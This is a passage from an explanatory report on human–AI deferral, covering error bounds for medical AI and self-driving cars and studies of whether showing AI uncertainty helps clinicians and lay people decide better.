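A reviewer who sees only the difficult cases will probably err more often than the 2% in the example, which came from an ordinary mix of cases. If the error rate on deferred cases is 10%, deferral costs 6 units and the threshold should be 12%. A hospital that kept the 4% threshold would have 27 errors per 1,000 cases, 20 of them made by the reviewer. Deferring only the worst 100 cases would reduce the total to 23.

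The mix of patients changes too. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 mammograms without a normal tag, compared with 6 in 1,000 overall. Seeing more cancers might keep radiologists alert, or reading only hard cases all day might exhaust them. The simulations can't settle this, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assume a change in workload doesn't affect how well people read.

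Reviewers' performance also varies from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. A rule that learned only a reviewer's average ability would send them too many cases when they perform worse than average and too few when they perform better.

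Their solution gives the deferral rule a running record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day. With a fixed rule, the system had a 0.792 chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than one without it. With the running record, that chance rose to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make differences between methods easier to see, so the gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller.

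The system's record of a reviewer's performance covers only deferred cases, so once it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it has no data to show when the radiologist has recovered. The system also gives the AI more cases when it rates the reviewer poorly, which is dangerous if it is the AI that has got worse.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed rule can work for new people. In a test on readers whose decisions it had not learned from, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British radiologist. The test didn't cover changes in the same reader over time.

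### Limited staff

Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer is always available at the same cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of deferral depend on how busy the experts are. If a queue raises the cost of a review from 1 unit to 4, the threshold in the example rises from 4% to 10%, so the AI decides riskier cases itself when the department is busy.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another method, which caps the share of cases the system can defer. This cap can conflict with an error bound. If the hospital in the example can review only 100 of every 1,000 cases, the AI must handle the other 900, and the hospital can no longer show that the AI's error rate on them is below 2%. The hospital then has to hire more reviewers, accept a backlog or give up the bound.

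Sometimes the cut-off is set to meet a workload target, and the error rate follows from it. One study in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* used a cut-off set so that the AI would clear about half of all examinations.

Deferral rates can also drift after the hospital has planned its staffing. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The maker had recommended recalibrating the AI first, but the team lacked the time and approvals.

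The time saved may be smaller than the share of cases automated, because the automated cases are the ones radiologists read quickly. PRAIM's radiologists spent a mean of 67 seconds on mammograms that the AI had not tagged as normal and 39 seconds on those it had. If they skipped the 59% of the AI group tagged as normal, they would save only about 46% of the reading time. Screen reading is also only part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that even halving screen-reading time would have a low to moderate effect on the total workload of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres.

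### Why driving is different

The risk of handing control to a driver depends on how much warning the driver gets, because the car keeps moving during the handover, whereas a scan doesn't change while it waits for a radiologist.

Suppose a driver makes a serious mistake in 2% of handovers with plenty of warning but 30% of those with three seconds' warning. (These figures are invented; we cover how well drivers really take over later.) At the costs used above, the threshold for handing over rises from 4% to 32%. With so little time, the car should usually keep control even when it has a substantial chance of error, and braking may be better than either choice.

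A self-driving car has to keep driving after it requests a handover. Its deferral rule therefore has to predict whether the car can drive safely for the 10 to 20 seconds that a Level 3 handover or stop can take, whereas a radiology program only has to assess the image it already has. That prediction is feasible for a motorway exit on the map but much harder for a lorry that swerves.

False alarms also add up quickly. A car that reassesses its situation ten times a second and wrongly signals for help in one of every 10,000 assessments would interrupt the driver about every 17 minutes.

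The closest match to clinical deferral is a driverless taxi stopping before it contacts a remote assistant for help, since a stationary car can usually wait for the answer.

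## How precisely are the error rates of medical AI and automated driving known?

For most medical AI sold in the United States, the regulator's public summary gives neither an error rate nor a bound on one. Waymo's driverless taxis are better documented. The company's public data give a fairly precise rate of injury crashes, but not yet of fatal ones. For cars that a driver supervises, the published figures describe the car and driver together, so they put no upper limit on how often the car itself errs.

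### What the FDA publishes

When the FDA lets a medical device onto the market, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Most AI devices get there through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require new clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023, 668 took this route, and their summaries leave out most of what a hospital would need to calculate a bound on a device's error rate.

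| Information | Share of the 691 summaries that give it |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Results for subgroups, such as women or older people | 8.7% |
| Evidence from a prospective study | 7.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Effect on patients, such as survival | Under 1% |

These counts don't cover confidence intervals, but a summary that omits sensitivity also omits its interval. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 150 of 300 people had a disease and the software detected 90% of those cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 84% to 94%, so it could be missing 6% to 16% of cases. If 30 of the sick people were over 75, the interval for that age group would be about 74% to 97% at the same detection rate.

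Later audits found much the same. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory specialists, a review of 903 devices cleared through August 2024 found that sensitivity and specificity were typically not available. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues could link only 2.5% of the 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial (HealthDay, 2026). AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* puts the figure for radiology at 3 of 1,059 devices. Researchers had tested only three of all 1,357 devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

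The FDA may know more than it publishes. Carey points out in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency releases summaries but omits most of what applicants submit. If a test is missing from a summary, the maker may still have run it, but a hospital has to ask the maker for the results, and a doctor using the software will probably never see them.

Some errors are discovered only after a device is on sale. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without clinical validation.

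### A sepsis alert at another hospital

Even a published accuracy figure may not hold at another hospital. Epic, a large American maker of medical records software, sold hospitals a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a 76–83% chance that the tool would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported a figure of 63% across 38,455 stays at their own hospital, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. At the alert level they studied, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

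Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the tool before they use it, and it has since revised the model. That may be fair, but it means the original figures did not bound the tool's performance at a hospital that had not tuned it. The Michigan study had so many patients that its 95% interval was only about two points wide, but the gap between its result and Epic's range was at least 13 points. The difference between hospitals mattered far more than sampling error, which is all that a confidence interval from a single hospital measures.

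### What makers must disclose

Many alerts of this kind are built into medical records software and fall outside the FDA's device review. Since January 2025, a different US rule has required federally certified records software to give its users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. People in the field often call such a list a model card.

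That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed it in a rule called HTI-5. ONC's earlier proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule drops 14 but still removes the model card requirement.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. This seems right, since a doctor treating a patient has no time to study a validation report,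 but a committee choosing between two sepsis alerts does. ONC's point about the FDA is also weak for the many tools the FDA doesn't review.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, and they can measure a tool's performance themselves by recording how often staff overrule it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a pilot in which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of the 22 may have been doubtful cases rather than errors, but nobody could raise that question without the records, which became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for them.

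The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Article 15 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. As the EU passed it in 2024, the Act treats most AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk, but leaves cars mainly to the vehicle approval rules. (We cover its timetable later.)

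These articles would fill many of the gaps in the FDA's summaries, but they don't expressly require a confidence interval. A maker could declare a sensitivity of 94% whether it tested 50 patients or 5,000. A hospital would also need the number of patients to calculate an error bound from that figure.

### How many miles a fatality bound takes

The most serious error an automated car can make is a fatal crash, but fatal crashes are so rare that bounding their rate requires an enormous amount of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

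American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so the average chance of a death in any one mile, *p*, was 0.0000000109. The rule of three, with each mile as a trial, then gives the distance *n*, in miles, that a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than average:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

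This is the shortest possible distance, because it assumes that nobody dies. Every death adds to the distance the fleet needs.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, says that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". This is consistent with the table, since average drivers would have about 11 deaths over that distance, and five or fewer could be enough to show that a fleet was no worse than they are.

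Measuring the death rate itself takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the average rate.

The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the system never changes. Makers update their software often, so by the time a fleet has driven 275 million miles, many of those miles will have been driven with versions no longer in use.

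### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to report a statistically significant rate of fatal crashes. It doesn't report that rate separately, but counts deaths together with serious injuries, which are more common.

The time needed to measure Waymo's fatality rate has become much shorter. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. By March 2026, the fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would reach a billion miles around the end of 2029.

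The data on less severe crashes are already strong. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. The counts below are calculated from those two figures, and the intervals are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
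|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The human crash rate comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities that don't get much snow. Waymo adjusts the rate for where in each city its cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages.

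The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human rate. The largest adjustment to that rate is for crashes not reported to the police. US government researchers estimate that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 697, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. That would still be a large improvement, but it is outside the interval of 79% to 85%.

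In September, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It assumed that each of 841 avoided crashes would have hurt at least one person, but 841 is a central estimate of the number of crashes avoided, so the true number could be lower. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 514.

Researchers outside Waymo have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The figure for all crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

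### Criticisms and replies

Some safety advocates think Waymo's figures make it look safer than it is. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group. The group found that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes happened with no passengers in the car, which leaves fewer people to injure however well the car drives.

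Waymo concedes that part of the benefit comes from its cars sometimes driving empty. But it says that its figures include injuries to anyone in a crash, inside the car or not, and that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty. The pedestrian results answer the objection best, because empty seats don't protect pedestrians. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

The advocates also object that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, against about 30% for human drivers. That share is weak evidence of how often Waymo crashes, because it rises when other types of crash become less frequent. By Waymo's figures, its rate of rear-end crashes with injuries is 48% lower than that of human drivers, which is its smallest improvement for any crash type, and its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96% lower.

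A third complaint is that Waymo's total mileage is "a drop in the bucket" beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This is right for deaths, as Waymo accepts, but wrong for injuries. The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group, and 183 injury crashes are plenty.

Choosing which human drivers to compare against is harder. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and *Better Than Whom?*, in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, discusses whether beating that average is a high enough standard. Waymo has compared its system's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model driver who is sober and watching the road. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

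Average drivers also have older cars, which offer less protection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises an analysis of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that accounts for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

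Crash rates also leave out mistakes that don't end in a crash. Waymo's cars have driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and one blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Hawkins notes that delays to emergency vehicles rarely appear in the data that companies must report.

Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most of Waymo's rivals, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for judging their safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage. This method works for every company that reports, but it can't show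 whether any of them crashes more often than a human driver.

### Tesla's figures and sealed files

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between collisions while a driver supervises the system now called Tesla Assisted Driving. In November 2025, it reported on its website about 5 million miles per major collision in North America, compared with about 0.7 million for the average American driver. This comparison is much less informative than Waymo's because owners choose when to switch the system on and may do so more often on easy roads. Tesla owners also drive newer cars than the average American.

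Outsiders can't check the crashes behind Tesla's figure as they can with Waymo, which lists the official report number of each crash it counts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of Tesla's reports to NHTSA from October 2025. In each crash, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Tesla stopped completely in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. The reports confirm that a driver assistance system was on in both cars. Tesla blacked out the account of what happened, the software version and whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, saying that these are confidential business information.

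A researcher would need those three fields most. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the two stops have a common cause or whether a later update fixed it. Outsiders also need the field on where the system was designed to work to tell whether the crashes belong in its error rate under approved conditions.

The Dutch regulator, RDW, has also kept the safety review behind its approval confidential as a commercial secret. According to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, Tesla asked for this in 2024. A regulator may well get more information from a manufacturer by promising secrecy, and RDW could have reached a sound decision on evidence it can't share. But drivers have to trust that decision without knowing what error rate, if any, it is based on.

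The distances that RDW has made public are too short to establish a precise error rate. By the rule of three, its 24 million kilometres of Dutch driving without a "relevant" incident are compatible with a true rate as high as one such incident every 8 million kilometres. If "relevant" meant fatal, that upper limit would be about 18 times the US average death rate. The distance driven in Europe before the approval was much shorter, so it would constrain the rate even less.

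### Why a supervised car's crash rate can't bound the car

Even complete crash records wouldn't show how well a supervised car drives by itself, because the driver prevents some of the crashes the car would otherwise have. If the car makes a dangerous error *r* times per mile and the driver catches a share *c* of those errors, the crash rate is *r*(1 − *c*), plus any crashes the driver causes. Cars with very different error rates can therefore have the same crash rate.

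| The car makes a dangerous error every | The driver catches | The pair crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 miles | 90% | 5 million miles |
| 50,000 miles | 99% | 5 million miles |
| 5,000 miles | 99.9% | 5 million miles |

The crash rate, excluding crashes that the driver causes, shows only that the car makes dangerous errors at least once every 5 million miles. To set an upper limit on the error rate, the maker would need to know how many of the car's errors drivers miss. Records of when drivers take over would help, but drivers often take over out of caution, so the maker would also have to simulate what the car would have done if they hadn't.

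Medical trials in which a person reads every case, such as MASAI, have the same limitation. Waymo's figures come closer to measuring the car alone, because its remote assistants can't react in time to prevent an imminent crash.

A good record is also weak evidence of how often a driver will crash if they pay less attention than the drivers who produced it. In the second row of the table, a driver who catches 98% of the errors instead of 99% will crash twice as often. A driver who falls asleep can expect a crash about every 500,000 miles in the first car and about every 5,000 miles in the third.

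## Do people rely on AI more appropriately when shown its uncertainty?

When people see how confident an AI is, they often change how much they follow it, but their decisions improve much less reliably. A radiologist might trust an AI's high-confidence readings, doubt its low-confidence ones and still diagnose no better than before, because doubting a reading helps only if the radiologist has a better answer.

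### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured trust and accuracy separately. They asked 72 people recruited online to guess whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts about each person, such as age, job and marital status. Participants guessed first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

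When participants could not see the AI's confidence scores, they chose its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Seeing the scores made them choose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at most lower levels. Their trust therefore matched the AI's reliability more closely, but final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. They usually struggled with the cases where its confidence was low, too.

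Suppose an AI states 55% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 55 of them. Someone who would get 52 right alone loses three correct answers by ignoring the AI, even though doubting it seems sensible. Someone who would get 65 right alone gains ten by ignoring it. Similarly, having the AI defer these cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person would get more of them right than the AI.

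The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a version of the AI without marital status, the most useful fact, and telling them so. This did not significantly change how much they trusted the AI. But the experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Sets of possible answers

A conformal prediction set lists more possible answers when the model is less sure, so its size shows the model's uncertainty. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from this. They ran a preregistered randomised trial, recording their main comparisons in advance. The 450 lay participants named objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in Wikipedia sentences.

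For each task, one group had no help, a second saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants the coverage. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. They were not consistently faster.

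Their reliance also seemed well matched to the guarantee. They picked an answer from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, within about one percentage point of the stated coverage on each task. These rates are averages, so someone could reject 5% of the sets, as the coverage suggests, but reject ones that contain the correct answer.

Much of the benefit may have come from having fewer answers to choose from, which the trial can't separate from the effect of showing uncertainty. People gained most when the set contained a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5 for the emotions task, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

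The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on that task, much more often than people who had its help. The model alone also did better on the Wikipedia task. By the strict standard from the first section, adding a person worsened performance on two of the three tasks.

In a Northwestern University experiment, 600 lay participants did a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels for each image (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*). Some had no AI help. Others saw the AI's top guess with a confidence score, its top ten guesses with confidence scores, or a conformal set. Most of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, so they no longer resembled the AI's training data.

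| Images | Average labels in the set | Accuracy with top guess | Accuracy with top ten | Accuracy with conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5 to 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard ordinary images, people's accuracy with conformal sets, which list several possible labels, fell to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 51 labels. People had to search a long list and often missed the right label when it was there. On easy altered images, a single guess with a confidence score worked better than a set.

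Prediction sets helped most on hard, altered images, where the AI's top guess was almost always wrong. The sets still contained the right label for nine in ten of these images, but only because they had grown to include so many labels. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover altered images, so other kinds of alteration could have made the sets much less reliable.

On the hard altered images with larger sets, people without AI help got 52.2% right, so showing the sets did not improve accuracy and the other two displays lowered it. On those with smaller sets, people without AI help got 23.6% right, and seeing the AI's top guess reduced this to 16.9%. Each group contained only ten images, so the particular images may explain some of the differences.

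### What a coverage guarantee leaves open

Participants in both experiments got no instructions on how to use a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the coverage guarantee doesn't determine how they should use it either. A set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely, so people can use it in several reasonable ways and reach different decisions.

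Suppose a program gives a doctor the set "mole or melanoma". The program's sets include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, and moles are 19 times as common as melanomas at the clinic. The doctor thinks a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of melanoma is above 10%.

- The doctor could keep the usual proportions within the set. Melanoma then gets a twentieth of the 90%, or 4.5%, and the patient goes home.
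- The doctor could treat both answers as equally likely. Melanoma gets 50%, and the patient has a biopsy.
- The doctor could prepare for the worst answer in the set. The patient has a biopsy whatever the odds.

The true chance of melanoma is the share of patients with this same set who turn out to have it, not 4.5% or 50%. The 90% doesn't give that share, because it is an average over all sets. A calibrated probability of 8% would be enough for the doctor to decide, because they could compare it with the 10% threshold.

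Even a calibrated probability can mislead a doctor who knows something the program doesn't, such as that a mole has recently changed shape. Hullman and colleagues point out that a person is often kept involved because of such extra knowledge. If the doctor had none, letting the program decide would usually be best.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had defended sets a month earlier in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They prove that sets are the best form of uncertainty for people who are risk-averse in the sense that they want the best outcome they can secure in all but a small share of cases. The best policy for these people is the third doctor's, which is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

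Hullman and colleagues accept that this rule may suit some medical decisions. But it depends on the sets being short and sensible. A list of 51 diagnoses will nearly always include something deadly, so a doctor following the rule would order tests for almost everyone. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the right class of cell but often included unlikely ones too, which would cause the same problem.

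Other researchers have changed the person's role. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labelled images more accurately when they could choose only from the AI's set of possible labels. This restriction stops people from choosing a wrong label outside the set, but also from choosing the right one when the set omits it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set first, and an algorithm combines it with the AI's predictions. This uses the person's own knowledge, though someone must still choose from the combined set.

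Participants in Cresswell's trial did better even without an agreed rule, which answers part of the objection. But all mistakes in that trial were equally serious, and Hullman's argument matters most when some mistakes are worse than others, as with melanoma.

### Trials with clinicians

Clinicians may gain more from uncertainty displays than lay people do, because they are more likely to have a better answer when the AI is unsure. They may also start out trusting the AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. In an earlier study, members of the public classifying paintings by period switched to correct advice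 more often and resisted wrong advice less often.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists were asked to check photographs of filled pill bottles and reject any that contained the wrong drug. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind it. The table gives the share of correct decisions, with the number of decisions calculated from the trial's design.

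| AI's advice | Decisions per group | Correct with advice alone | Correct with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong fill | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a wrong fill | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject a correct fill | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The paper concludes that showing uncertainty protects against advice to approve the wrong drug. Its evidence is the third row, where the difference is 25 correct decisions against 23. Overall, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were slightly less accurate than those who used the AI without seeing it (93.1% against 94.2%), though both groups were more accurate than pharmacists without AI (91.3%).

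Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because giving a patient the wrong drug is much worse than checking a bottle twice. Across all four rows, the group that saw the uncertainty let through 18 wrong fills, compared with 34 in the other group, and rejected 86 correct fills, compared with 52. It needlessly rejected about two more correct fills for each extra wrong fill it caught, which seems worthwhile.

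Showing the AI's uncertainty would look less useful in a real pharmacy, where wrong fills are rarer. In the trial, 24% of the bottles contained the wrong drug. If only 1.5% did and pharmacists behaved the same way, they would needlessly reject about 44 correct fills for each extra wrong one they caught. The researchers also chose cases so that the AI was right only 79% of the time, although its usual accuracy is above 98%. A more accurate AI would make fewer errors for pharmacists to catch and might give them less reason to hesitate.

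An AI can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure, and chose treatments. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld the predictions that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

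On those diagnoses, clinicians working alone were right 66% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 56% when they saw the wrong predictions, but only to 64% when they saw the abstention message instead. Abstention prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but it also changed the mistakes clinicians made. The share of diagnoses they missed rose from 39% to 46%, though this could be due to chance. They also missed 35% more of the treatments patients needed, a statistically significant increase.

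When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, some clinicians may have thought this meant the disease was absent, even though all of them had passed a check that they understood the message. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn their attention to other diseases.

This result weakens the evidence from the simulations of deferral described earlier. CoDoC's results, for example, assume that doctors judge a deferred case as they would if no AI existed. Jabbour and colleagues also used an almost ideal filter, since they knew which predictions were wrong, and a real filter would let more bad advice through.

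Smaller studies suggest that experts respond weakly to uncertainty, or in ways that are hard to interpret. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis at 7.82 when the AI showed high confidence and 7.69 when it showed uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts could see uncertainty scores but still agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the experts had no warning that they were wrong. The experts did not classify the same cells without scores, so we can't tell whether the scores helped.

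In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of the disease. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they finished each review about 15% sooner. Greater trust and faster review are good if the outlines were accurate, but dangerous if they were not.

A larger test may come from a trial that UCSF has registered. It will measure whether showing clinicians 95% confidence intervals around an AI's predictions improves their diagnoses when they assess chest pain or breathlessness, including when the predictions are deliberately misleading.

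### Hedging by language models

Language models usually express uncertainty in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects reliance by asking 404 lay participants medical questions, which some answered with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Hedging reduced over-reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

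The researchers wrote those answers, so they could choose where to express doubt. Real models may not express doubt where they are likely to be wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. Readers can't use that kind of confidence to decide which answers to trust.

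AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers used a language model's diagnostic suggestions and its reasons for them. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, but good reasoning also persuaded readers to accept wrong suggestions. The researchers thought that more expert readers might be harder to mislead, but this finding is tentative because the study had only ten readers.

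### One accuracy figure for the whole system

Clinicians often want to know how accurate a system is overall. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), nurses rated conformal intervals clear and useful, but one wanted more information on accuracy before acting on them.

A single accuracy figure can make people rely on a system more or less in general, but it can't show them which answers to doubt because it is the same for every case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy review several experiments in which high accuracy figures increased trust. In one, by Lai and Tan, an AI detected deceptive text with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for people alone. Stating the AI's accuracy led people to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their results improved because the AI was so much better than they were, and they would have done better still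 by accepting every answer.

There is less evidence from experts. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists saw statistics on their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their results with its help, then read more prostate scans. The feedback did not significantly improve their performance with the AI, and they still did worse than the AI alone because they followed its advice too rarely.

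Showing clinicians detailed performance figures for an AI doesn't necessarily increase their trust in it. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat by telehealth. Clinicians rated their trust in an AI at 4.65 when they saw its performance figures, compared with 4.95 for a familiar scoring system. The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether the figures helped clinicians reject bad advice.

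An accuracy figure can also go out of date. (Physicians who were told that an AI was 96% accurate, and then missed its decline, appear in the next section.)

### Uncertainty displays in cars

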